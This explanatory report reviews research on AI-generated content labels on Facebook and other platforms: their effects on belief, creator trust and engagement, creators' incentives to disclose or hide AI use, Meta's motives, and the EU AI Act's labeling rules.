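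The label's position also affects where people look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of AI content on TikTok and Instagram, found that Meta's labels often stayed hidden until the user expanded the post's description, and that Instagram's browser version showed none. Survey experiments always keep the label on screen, so their results probably overstate the effect of labels on Meta's apps.

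### Believing the content

Wittenberg and her coauthors ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they believed the post's main claim.

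In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) If the answers follow a bell curve, that drop moves the average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabeled group to about the 44th. In the second experiment, mentioning AI lowered belief by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Many people who would have believed the fake without a label must therefore still have believed it with one.

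Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), found a larger effect in an experiment closer to what people see on Meta's apps. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six posts had real news photographs, and six had pictures that AI had generated or altered. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

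Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The German participants judged whether an event had taken place, which depends more directly on the picture than a claim in a caption does. They also saw real and artificial pictures side by side, and by 2025 the public knew more about generative AI. But the German participants were well educated and had an average age of 31, so the result may not apply to Facebook's older users.

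Research on written content is more mixed. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work, though they did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". Li and Yang, by contrast, found that labels had no significant effect on the perceived accuracy or credibility of articles.

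Even when people think a labeled text is less accurate, they may still accept its argument. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on a nationally representative British sample, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of content about a policy and people's interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no difference to that shift even though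 most participants believed them, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*.

This makes sense because an argument for paying athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. A photograph of a flooded street, by contrast, counts as evidence only because a camera recorded the street, so someone who learns that AI made the picture loses the reason to believe it. Labels should therefore matter more for pictures that seem to prove something than for pictures that illustrate an opinion or stir an emotion. A labeled AI video of a shivering dog could still persuade people to support an animal shelter, much as the labeled policy messages persuaded readers.

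There is less evidence on video than on still images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, usually of real people. The warnings made viewers more skeptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers could not reliably tell them apart.

### Labels about process and labels about deception

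Facebook's ordinary "AI content" label is a process label, which describes how a picture was made. The rare "High Risk AI" label is closer to a deception label, which warns that a post may mislead. The difference matters because people can illustrate true stories with AI images and false ones with real photographs.

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and her coauthors tested these combinations by showing 1,354 people 24 posts, six of each kind in the table. One group saw labels on every AI-generated image and on none of the real photographs.

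| Picture | Claim in the post (an example from the experiment) | AI label? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No | Yes |
| Human-made | Someone has seen an unknown species in Chernobyl | No | No |
| AI-generated | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | Yes | No |

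A viewer who treats the label as a sign of falsehood will judge the first and last posts correctly and the other two wrongly. The participants' answers shifted in this way. Labels made them less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as lawmakers hope, but also more hesitant about true claims illustrated the same way. On Facebook, people could therefore doubt a real famine if a charity illustrates it with a labeled AI picture.

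Part of the problem is how people understand a label's wording. Epstein and colleagues (2023) compared several terms, and their results, which Pawelczyk and Höltervennhoff both summarize, favor "AI-generated" for labeling how content was made. People correctly connected that term with AI, and it had fairly neutral associations in the United States, Mexico and Brazil. They took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

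Wittenberg and her coauthors tested whether stronger wording works better against fakes. In their first experiment, labels reading "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, compared with 0.14 for "AI-Generated". Only the difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, they combined notices about how an image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". A label with both the AI notice and the warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Both parts contributed to the drop, but neither strengthened the other's effect.

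Participants said the labels that mentioned AI helped them most to understand how the picture was made. On average, they also rated every label as at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true. The "AI-Generated" label does not mention truth, so participants had made that connection themselves.

Pawelczyk and his coauthors found that the two kinds of label had almost the same effect. "Misleading" lowered belief by 0.28 standard deviations and "AI-generated" by 0.27. They suggest that viewers treat any label as a general signal to be careful. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated media in the post, so both labels disclosed the use of AI. The result does not show how a warning that didn't mention AI would have worked.

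Process labels, which disclose the use of AI, are much easier for a platform to apply to millions of posts than labels that call a post misleading. Metadata can show that AI made a picture of a hospital, but someone has to find out whether a mob really attacked the hospital before the platform can call the post misleading. If Meta only wants to tell people that AI was used, it can reasonably put the same neutral label on all AI-generated posts, although some viewers will still read it as a verdict on the story.

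Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments that people avoided content with ambiguous AI labels more than content with clear labels or no label. They attribute this mainly to the discomfort of conflicting information. The new label, "AI content", is probably clearer than the earlier "AI info", but most of the experiments described here tested the more explicit "AI-generated", so their results may not apply exactly to the new label.

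### How labels change the view of unlabeled posts

Once viewers know that Facebook labels AI pictures, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with warnings on false news. They attached fact-check warnings to some headlines and compared people who had seen warnings with people who had seen none. Pawelczyk and his coauthors report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a warning lowered belief in the headline that carried it by 0.032 and raised belief in headlines without a warning by 0.011, about a third as much. Pennycook and his coauthors called this rise in belief the implied truth effect, because people seem to assume that an unmarked story has passed a check. In a second experiment with larger warnings, both effects grew and the ratio between them stayed similar.

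With AI labels, some of this extra trust is justified. If nobody labels a real photograph by mistake, the chance that an unlabeled picture is AI-generated is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)]

where a is the share of all pictures that are AI-generated and c is the share of those that have a label. Suppose 20 percent of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated. If half of them have labels, the chance that an unlabeled picture is AI-generated falls from 20 to 11 percent. If 90 percent have labels, it falls to about 2 percent. Viewers are therefore right to trust an unlabeled picture somewhat more. But c is an average over all AI pictures, and people who want to deceive label far fewer of theirs than florists do. For pictures from a fake news Page, the missing label is almost no evidence of authenticity.

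The German experiment directly tested whether AI labels have this effect. Pawelczyk and his coauthors labeled three of the six AI pictures shown to each participant in the label groups, and left the other three and all the real photographs unlabeled. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabeled pictures by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.057 standard deviations. This "implied authenticity" effect was about a fifth as large as the direct effect of a label.

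The increase was not necessarily harmful. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant and made people's answers more accurate. Belief in unlabeled AI pictures rose by only 0.011, which could have been chance. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ, so it is still unclear how much labels increase trust in unlabeled AI pictures.

These estimates give a rough threshold above which labels do more good than harm. A label lowers belief in an AI picture by about 0.09, while the spillover raises belief in an unlabeled one by 0.011 to 0.019. Average belief in AI pictures therefore falls if more than about 11 to 17 percent of them are labeled. The calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same when there are fewer labels. It also counts every picture equally, although an unlabeled video of a fake bombing can do far more harm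 than an unlabeled picture of a beach.

Höltervennhoff and her coauthors found that participants who saw labels became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Better detection could not remove this effect, since the labels were already accurate in the group where every AI image had one. People apparently took a missing label as support for the caption, not just as a sign that the image was human-made. On Facebook, someone who passes off an old photograph of one war as news from another could benefit in the same way, even if Meta labeled every AI picture correctly.

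The effect may be weaker on Facebook than in this experiment, because the researchers told participants in the label groups that the platform had a system for labeling images that might be AI-generated. Many Facebook users have probably never heard of Meta's rule, so they wouldn't draw conclusions from a missing label. As more users learn about the rule, more could make this mistake.

Mistakes can also reduce trust in the labels. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and her coauthors held focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the European Union. Many said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw wrong ones. Half worried more about unlabeled AI images than about labeled real photographs, and a few were surprised that a real photograph could be labeled. Most still wanted labels. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that users generally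 value labels and would prefer them on all AI-generated content.

### Trusting the creator

A label can also change what viewers think of the person who posted the content. If a baker's picture of a cake is labeled as AI-generated, viewers may be sure that she sells the cake but still think less of her for not photographing it.

Using eight experiments and data from TikTok, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) found that disclosing AI use weakens "parasocial connection", the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator they have never met. They found no sign that concern about quality or a general dislike of AI was responsible. The bond weakened partly because people thought the creator had made less effort. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary of the research, participants rated the creator's effort 15.6 percent lower and felt 14.5 percent less connected.

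The effect disappeared when the AI tool, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters, seemed complicated to use. A label that says only "AI content" does not distinguish an artist who spent two days on a picture from someone who typed one sentence, so viewers may give both the same low credit for effort. The result may not apply to openly artificial influencers such as Aitana Lopez, whose followers expect AI.

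Disclosing AI use also lowers trust in people and organizations other than social media creators. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI-generated content, reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. It also describes work by Li and Lu on news organizations that used AI-generated images. Readers responded better when the organization said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, but they still trusted it less than if it had used photographs.

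Readers may trust a publisher less if they merely suspect it of using AI images. In the British experiment by Adena and her coauthors, people who thought the news picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and perceived its quality as lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. Labels slightly reduced the gap, so a publisher that labels its AI images might lose less trust than one that doesn't but whose readers suspect AI anyway.

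A label can lower people's opinion of a picture they would otherwise prefer. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated professional-looking headshots. They rated the AI-generated ones higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but disclosing the use of AI lowered the quality ratings.

### Liking and sharing

People share posts for many reasons besides believing them, and an AI-generated picture can still be funny with a label on it. In both of Wittenberg's experiments, the "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would like, share or comment on a post. The estimated drop in willingness to share was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. The labels "Manipulated" and "False" reduced both sharing and liking in the first experiment. Gamage and her coauthors also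 found no significant change in engagement with any of their ten label designs.

Other experiments did find a drop in engagement. Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share headlines with an AI label, even true ones. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another, with labels describing the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Identical content got less engagement when the label mentioned AI, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. The decline was substantial for "AI-generated" but much smaller for "AI-enhanced", and it was largest for emotional content. Facebook uses a single visible label on ordinary posts, so viewers can't tell from it whether content was AI-enhanced or AI-generated.

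People's survey answers may differ from what they do on their phones, so data from real platforms deserve more weight. Carney and her coauthors analyzed 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts after TikTok introduced its disclosure policy. Science Says reports that posts disclosed as AI-generated received 7 to 8 percent fewer likes and about 7 percent fewer comments and shares. These are the best available estimates for a real platform, and the accompanying experiments support the view that the label itself causes some of the loss. But TikTok creators decide which posts to label, and their labeled posts may differ from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

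The TikTok result doesn't necessarily contradict Wittenberg's. The margin of error for liking in her first experiment ran from a drop of 0.14 standard deviations to a rise of 0.09, so the experiment could easily have missed a small decline. A survey of a few thousand people might not detect a 7 percent loss, even though a creator with a million followers would notice it.

Two other sets of platform data are harder to interpret. Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, studied a large video platform before and after it introduced a disclosure policy, comparing categories with many AI videos to categories with few. In their preliminary results, AI videos received fewer plays and likes after the policy began, but labeled AI videos received more engagement than unlabeled ones. They suggest that disclosure eases viewers'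 distrust. However, more professional creators may be more likely both to follow the rules and to make popular videos. The audit *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI posts on TikTok, but this comparison also cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content.

Viewers may also like AI videos less, with or without a label. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 47,288 pairs of similar viewings on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users, apparently Kuaishou, where several of the researchers work. The study identified AI videos by metadata from the platform's creation tools. The share of viewings that lasted beyond a minimum time was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos, and the share that reached the end was 2.7 points lower. These figures measure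 a preference for human-made videos, not the effect of a label. If the same preference exists on Facebook, a creator whose labeled AI pictures do badly might wrongly blame the label.

The platform's recommendation system also showed AI videos to fewer people than similar human-made ones, and for a shorter time. The researchers found this consistent with viewers' weaker interest. If Facebook's ranking works the same way, a labeled post could lose reach because of the label, the AI-generated content itself, or both.

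A randomized trial on a real platform could separate the two. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered trial for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. It has one control group and four groups that see different versions of an AI label, and it is designed to measure credibility and engagement.

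## What creators and Meta stand to gain from labels

A creator who posts a realistic AI picture on Facebook can lose views with or without a label. Whether labeling is the better choice depends on how likely Meta is to detect that the picture is AI-generated and how quickly the creator can recover lost views.

### When disclosure pays

A simple model of this choice needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that Meta detects the AI early, before the post has received many recommended views
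- c is the share of its views that a post loses because of the label
- r is the share of its views that would come from recommendations
- d is the share of those recommended views that the creator loses before adding the label and becoming eligible again

Let 1 stand for all the views the post would get with no label and no restriction. A creator who discloses the AI gets 1 − c. A creator who hides it gets 1 if Meta doesn't detect it. If Meta does, the creator first loses dr, then adds the label and loses a share c of what is left, which leaves (1 − c)(1 − dr). On average, hiding the AI therefore brings

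(1 − p) + p(1 − c)(1 − dr)

Disclosure pays when 1 − c is greater than this. Multiplying out the last term and moving everything without d to the right-hand side gives

p(1 − c)dr > (1 − p) + p(1 − c) − (1 − c)

The right-hand side simplifies to c(1 − p), so disclosure pays when

p(1 − c)dr > c(1 − p)

The left side is the extra loss a creator risks by hiding the AI, and the right side is what the creator can hope to save by avoiding the label. Solving for p gives the threshold:

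p > c / [c + (1 − c)dr]

In an invented example, a post would get 10,000 views without a label, half of them from recommendations (r = 0.5), and the label reduces its views by a tenth (c = 0.1). The post gets 9,000 views if the creator discloses and 10,000 if the creator successfully hides the AI use. If Meta catches the creator and the post loses all its recommended views (d = 1), 4,500 remain, so disclosure gets more views on average when the chance of being caught (p) is above 0.18. If the creator then adds the label quickly and the post loses only a fifth of its recommended views (d = 0.2), 8,100 remain, and p must be above 0.53.

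The table shows the threshold for p at the same label cost. Its outer columns are for the bakery, which gets 20 percent of its views from recommendations, and the railway Page, which gets 80 percent.

| Recommended views lost before the label is on | Bakery (r = 0.2) | Middle case (r = 0.5) | Railway Page (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 18% | 12% |
| A fifth | 74% | 53% | 41% |
| 1.5 percent (label added within about an hour) | 97% | 94% | 90% |

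The bottom row is a problem for Meta because a creator who checks notifications all day does best to leave the label off and wait for a notice, unless Meta catches at least nine in ten unlabeled posts. Since Meta lets creators correct honest mistakes with little penalty, those who omit labels deliberately also lose little.

The result also depends heavily on c. If the label doesn't reduce views, creators gain from disclosing whenever there is any chance of detection. If it reduces views by 30 percent, the thresholds in the middle column rise to 46 percent for a total loss and 81 percent for a loss of a fifth. The drop of 7 to 8 percent in likes on TikTok suggests that c is fairly small, but views may not fall by the same amount as likes, and the effect surely varies from post to post.

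Creators may also know more about p than the model assumes, because Instagram can warn them before they post. According to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), a watermark can also trigger the warning. Creators who see it know that detection is almost certain, while those who don't see it know that the file passed at least one check. A creator who wants to deceive viewers could therefore label only the files that trigger the warning, or alter them and try again.

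### The risk to the whole account

The model so far treats each post separately, but repeated omissions can lead Meta to restrict the whole account. Let a be the number of views the account would then lose, measured in posts, and q the chance that one more detection triggers the restriction. Disclosure now pays when

p[(1 − c)dr + qa] > c(1 − p)

An account that publishes 20 other posts a month, each getting half its views from recommendations, would lose ten posts' worth of views during a month's restriction. If one detection in ten leads to such a restriction, the account loses an extra post's worth of views per detection on average (qa = 1). For the creator who labels quickly and loses only a fifth of the recommended views, the threshold falls from 53 percent to about 8 percent.

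The threat to the account could therefore provide most of the deterrence. But creators have to guess q, because Meta has not said how many omissions it tolerates. Also, a is small for anyone who can easily replace an account. A photographer who has spent ten years gathering followers has far more to lose than someone who runs 50 interchangeable Pages.

### Why honest creators might label too much

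Wrong flags create a similar problem for people who have nothing to disclose. Suppose a photographer has only corrected the colors of a real photograph, which Meta exempts, and half of its views would come from recommendations. If Meta flags it anyway, the photo would lose about a third of its total views if the photographer waited three days for a review, by the rough estimate used earlier for delays. It would lose about a tenth if the photographer added a false label within the hour.

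Before posting, the photographer doesn't know whether Meta will flag the picture. If the photographer would insist on a review after a wrong flag, adding a false AI label in advance is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong flag is above roughly 30 percent, and few people face a risk that high. But if wrong flags count toward an account restriction, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 8 percent. The penalty that deters people from hiding their use of AI also pushes careful photographers to label pictures that don't need it.

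Some creators may stop using the tool instead. The jeweler whose background remover triggers a flag on nearly every product photo could cut out the rings by hand, which makes sense if avoiding a 10% loss of views is worth the extra work.

The label may also change how people use AI, because it gives careful artists no visible credit for extra work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, a study led by Ekaterina Jussupow of TU Darmstadt, examines how creators respond when they know in advance that their audience will learn they used AI. Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* explains the worry behind the study, that mandatory disclosure might weaken the human contribution it is supposed to make visible.

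### What creators have done so far

Before December 2026, someone who left the AI label off a Facebook post ran almost no risk. Many people labeled their AI posts anyway, at least on other apps. *Drowning in AI Slop*, which examined 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, found that creators had added 42 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and 37 percent of those on TikTok. Some presumably wanted to be honest or follow the rules, even if labels reduced their views. Others may have lost no views because their audience came for the AI and didn't mind the label.

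These figures don't show how many creators didn't disclose their use of AI, but earlier audits reviewed in the same paper give a better idea. In June 2025, about half of the AI content in popular TikTok searches had some form of disclosure, compared with less than a quarter on Instagram, although both apps already required labels on realistic AI video. In a later study of TikTok accounts run largely by AI agents, the owners had labeled 30 percent of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12 percent, while TikTok had labeled only 1 percent.

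TikTok can remove unlabeled posts, so a creator there risks losing all of a post's views. But if a label reduces views by a tenth, disclosure leads to more views on average only when the chance of detection is above 10 percent. When that chance is around 1 percent, the model predicts that people who care only about views won't disclose that they used AI, and more than half of these posts had no disclosure.

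Realistic fakes about subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump often go unlabeled, though disclosure matters most for these posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* annotated 500 of its collected posts by hand and found 43 realistic fakes among those from searches on such subjects. Only 14 had one of the platform's AI labels. Posts found through words such as "deepfake" or "madewithai" were labeled more often, and the paper suggests that people who mention AI in their captions are also more willing to disclose it.

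The model's explanation is that someone who writes "madewithai" under a picture has already told viewers, so a label would lose them almost no views. A fake war video may be worthless to its creator once people know it is fake. If a label would lose such a video 80 percent of its views, and half of its views come from recommendations, the creator can expect more views by hiding the AI use unless the chance of detection is above 89 percent, even if a caught creator loses every recommended view. The penalty is therefore least effective against the posts that could do the most harm.

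Careless creators may already face high enough odds of detection to make labeling worthwhile. In September 2026, researchers tested Instagram with 17 AI-generated files, most of which still had their AI markers, and Instagram automatically labeled 14. But the researchers also found that platforms strip most of these markers after an upload, so reposted copies are probably less likely to be detected.

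*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how creators react when a platform tightens its rules. The digital art platform it studied first required creators to disclose AI use, then began detecting it from metadata and adding labels automatically. Fewer artists evaded the label after the first change, but evasion rose again after the second, which the researchers attribute to artists adapting to predictable detection.

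After the platform began labeling works automatically, unlabeled works also received more engagement and sales, apparently because people took the missing label as a sign of human work. Automatic detection can therefore increase both the chance of being labeled and the benefit of avoiding it. The effect is probably stronger among people who pay for human-made art than among a bakery's customers, who mainly want to know its opening hours. But Meta has said publicly which metadata it reads, so creators on Facebook know what to remove to avoid a label.

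### When disclosure helps a creator

Influencers face a similar choice about whether to disclose that a company paid for a post. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) compared ordinary posts with disclosed and undisclosed ads in several countries. Undisclosed ads got more engagement than disclosed ones in Germany and the United States, but less in Brazil. Ordinary posts generally got more engagement than either kind of ad, which suggests that followers dislike the advertising more than the disclosure.

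Disclosure can even attract viewers. Li (2026), in *Signaling in Paid Product Placements*, argues that influencers on the streaming site Twitch disclose prominently as a strategic signal to their audience. An illustrator known for inventive AI pictures might gain from the "AI content" label in the same way. In the model, c would then be negative, and the illustrator would benefit from disclosing even if Meta never detected unlabeled AI content.

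*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which creators can also choose not to use AI. In the model, viewers accept AI more readily in some fields than in others, and they lose trust in a creator whom the platform catches hiding it. Creators whose viewers dislike AI most tend to work without it, while those whose viewers accept it tend to use it and disclose it, and those in between tend to use it and hide it.

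Their formula shows how much a penalty can increase disclosure. Suppose the platform detects 60 percent of hidden AI content and AI work is as good as human work. Suppose also that viewers value labeled content 20 percent less when they learn the creator hid the AI than when the creator disclosed it. Without a penalty, a creator who uses AI gains from disclosure only if the content keeps at least 77 percent of its value once labeled. A penalty worth 30 percent of a human-made post's revenue lowers that figure to 42 percent, and many more creators disclose.

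The loss of trust may be smaller on Facebook than in Wu and her coauthors' model. A creator can add the label after receiving Meta's notice, and people who see the post later may assume that the creator disclosed the AI from the start. If so, Meta has to rely more on the penalty. The researchers also find that creators as a group earn less under mandatory disclosure, even where it raises the platform's profit.

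### Earning money from mass-produced AI posts

Facebook pays some creators according to how well their posts do. In August 2024, 404 Media traced many of the stranger AI pictures on Facebook to people in countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines who earned money from Facebook's bonus program for popular posts. Later that year, Meta began to merge that program with its payments for ads on videos and reels. The merged program also pays for photos and text posts, so a Page can earn money from pictures that take a few seconds to generate.

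Other Pages earn their money elsewhere. In early 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook Pages that posted many AI images. Some Pages sent people to websites full of ads, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. Facebook had not labeled any of the images, probably because Meta had not yet begun to label other companies' AI images. Facebook recommended some of them to people who did not follow the Pages.

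A Page that earns its money by posting in volume has a strong reason to label its posts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it publishes 100 AI pictures a day, each gets 1,000 views, and Facebook pays 10 cents per 1,000 views. The Page earns $300 a month. If labels reduced its views by a tenth, it would lose $30 a month. If 80 percent of its views come from recommendations, an account restriction that ended those recommendations would cost it $240 a month.

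Meta could also catch such a Page with a low detection rate. If it detected a random one in ten of the Page's unlabeled pictures and restricted accounts after three detections, the Page would have a 99.8 percent chance of reaching that limit within its first 100 pictures. Actual detections are not random, however, and an operator who removes the metadata from every file in the same way may escape detection on nearly all of them.

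Creators will probably label more of their mass-produced AI pictures, but they may not post many fewer. The Page in the example still earns $270 after labeling everything, and its costs are close to zero. Reports on the December rule mention recommendations but not payments, so an unlabeled post might even keep earning money from followers' views.

According to YouTube, a disclosure label alone does not affect whether a video can earn money. But Gamble, in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*, notes that YouTube may refuse to pay for generic, repetitive or template-based content, including some videos with AI personas. Snapchat has stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Both measures reduce the profit from mass-producing videos, even when the creator discloses the use of AI.

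Under a comparable Meta rule, in place since July 2025, accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts can lose access to Facebook's payments and much of their reach. That rule may not apply to a newly generated picture of a crying veteran, because the picture doesn't copy anyone's post.

### What Meta gains

Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, and it can sell ads between AI pictures as easily as between photographs, as long as people keep scrolling. When Facebook stops recommending an unlabeled post, it shows people another post instead. The creator loses views, but Meta loses little or no advertising revenue unless the replacement is duller. Detecting AI content and reviewing disputed cases probably cost Meta more than the lost views do.

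Meta also has a direct interest in AI-generated content. Harrison Dupré points out that the company has remade itself as an AI company, invests heavily in advanced AI and has built its chatbot into Facebook and Instagram. It offers advertisers tools that generate pictures for their ads. In September 2025, it introduced Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and the following month Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add another huge body of content to what friends and creators already post. If labels led people to avoid all AI content, Meta would lose some of what it hopes to gain from that investment.

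But EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* warns that unreliable detection could drive people off Meta's apps if they no longer know what to trust. Human creators might leave too. Kim, Jin and Lee, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied the Japanese art site Pixiv after the launch of an AI image generator. Illustrators' posts received fewer bookmarks, and those who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Facebook would have a similar problem if photographers decided they could no longer compete for attention there.

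Labels help creators more with trust than with competition. A photographer who posts a picture of a real viaduct still competes with many labeled AI-generated pictures of viaducts that don't exist, though some viewers may now choose the real one.

Meta gives trust and transparency as its reasons for labeling AI content. Nick Clegg wrote in 2024 that users had told the company "they appreciate transparency around this new technology", according to WHYY. When Instagram tested its optional account label in May 2026, a message in the app said the label "builds trust by helping your audience understand what they're seeing".

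Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* argued that if Meta really wanted to build trust, it could make the labels mandatory or even limit the reach of accounts that refused them. Meta has since done both for accounts that feature an AI-generated person, so this objection is now much weaker.

EMARKETER's criticism has held up better. It suggested that Meta might be trying to normalize creators who rely on AI, since an account label presents AI content as a legitimate category that Meta can later recommend and help people earn money from. The December rule fits this reading because creators who add the label keep full access to recommendations.

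The two accounts are compatible, because a label that reassures people can also make them more comfortable with a feed full of AI pictures. Meta would benefit from both effects.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Meta's motives would be easier to judge when trust and revenue conflict, as with an unlabeled AI video that millions of people enjoy. If Meta cares mainly about trust, it should check the most widely viewed posts first, because they can mislead the most people. If it cares mainly about engagement, it has a reason to delay those checks. In Wu and her coauthors' model, a platform that simply maximizes profit sets a high penalty while AI content is worth little, a moderate one as the content improves, and none once it is very valuable. If Meta became more lenient as AI videos grew more popular, that would support the view that its motives are mainly commercial.

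Meta's treatment of advertisers is another test of its account. It now requires a visible AI label on ordinary posts, but it often puts the label on ads behind a menu. There may be an innocent explanation, such as limited space beside the word "Sponsored". Still, the label is least visible where it could most directly discourage people from paying Meta. Equally prominent labels on ads would be good evidence for the company's account, because they might cost it money.

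Meta publishes label counts, but to settle the question it would also have to report how quickly it restricts unlabeled posts and how many people have seen them by then. A European Union database of platforms' moderation decisions provides a little more evidence. According to *Drowning in AI Slop*, about 9 percent of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and Instagram had removed or demoted the content in nearly all of those cases. Meta was already acting against some AI content, but the entries don't show whether it spared popular posts.

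Internal documents could be more revealing, because they might show whether Meta's staff estimated how much the AI labeling rule would reduce engagement, and whether that estimate influenced how strictly they decided to enforce it. Reuters drew on such documents for a November 2025 report on advertising fraud, which said Meta had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive.

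## Laws that require AI labels

A creator who doesn't label an AI-generated Facebook post may lose views and, in some countries, may also be breaking the law. Labeling laws put duties on the company that develops an AI tool, the person who posts what the tool made, or the platform that shows the post. The European Union's AI Act puts them on developers and people who post, while India expects platforms such as Facebook to check what their users declare.

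### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It creates separate duties for developers and users, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Companies that offer AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. They are exempt if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.

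The Act requires "deployers" who make a deepfake to tell viewers that it is artificial. Deployers are businesses, public bodies and people who use an AI system for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes. The developer's hidden mark does not count as disclosure, because viewers can't see it.

Facebook has neither duty when it only shows other people's posts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only distributes content is not a deployer. The Commission still strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. If a travel company posts an unlabeled deepfake, the company, not Facebook, has broken the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

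Developers and deployers who break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a studio with a turnover of €200,000 could pay at most €6,000. Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce the Act.

According to the law firm Reed Smith, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave developers until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement for generative systems already on the market before 2 August. That extension has now ended, and it never applied to deployers, who have had to disclose new deepfakes since August. Nobody has to mark or label deepfakes made before 2 August, so Facebook will keep receiving old AI pictures that lawfully have no mark.

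### What the EU counts as a deepfake

Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble "existing" people, objects, places, animals or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. The railway Page's steam train on an invented viaduct and Mia, the invented travel blogger, would therefore probably both qualify.

The guidelines also address several cases that Meta's examples leave open. The Commission excludes impossible scenes that could not mislead anyone, such as an elephant driving a car, so a violin-playing horse would need no label under the Act. It also says edits such as removing a passerby from the background may be too minor to create a deepfake. Replacing a background for clearly aesthetic reasons can be minor too, but a similar change to a news photograph may not be.

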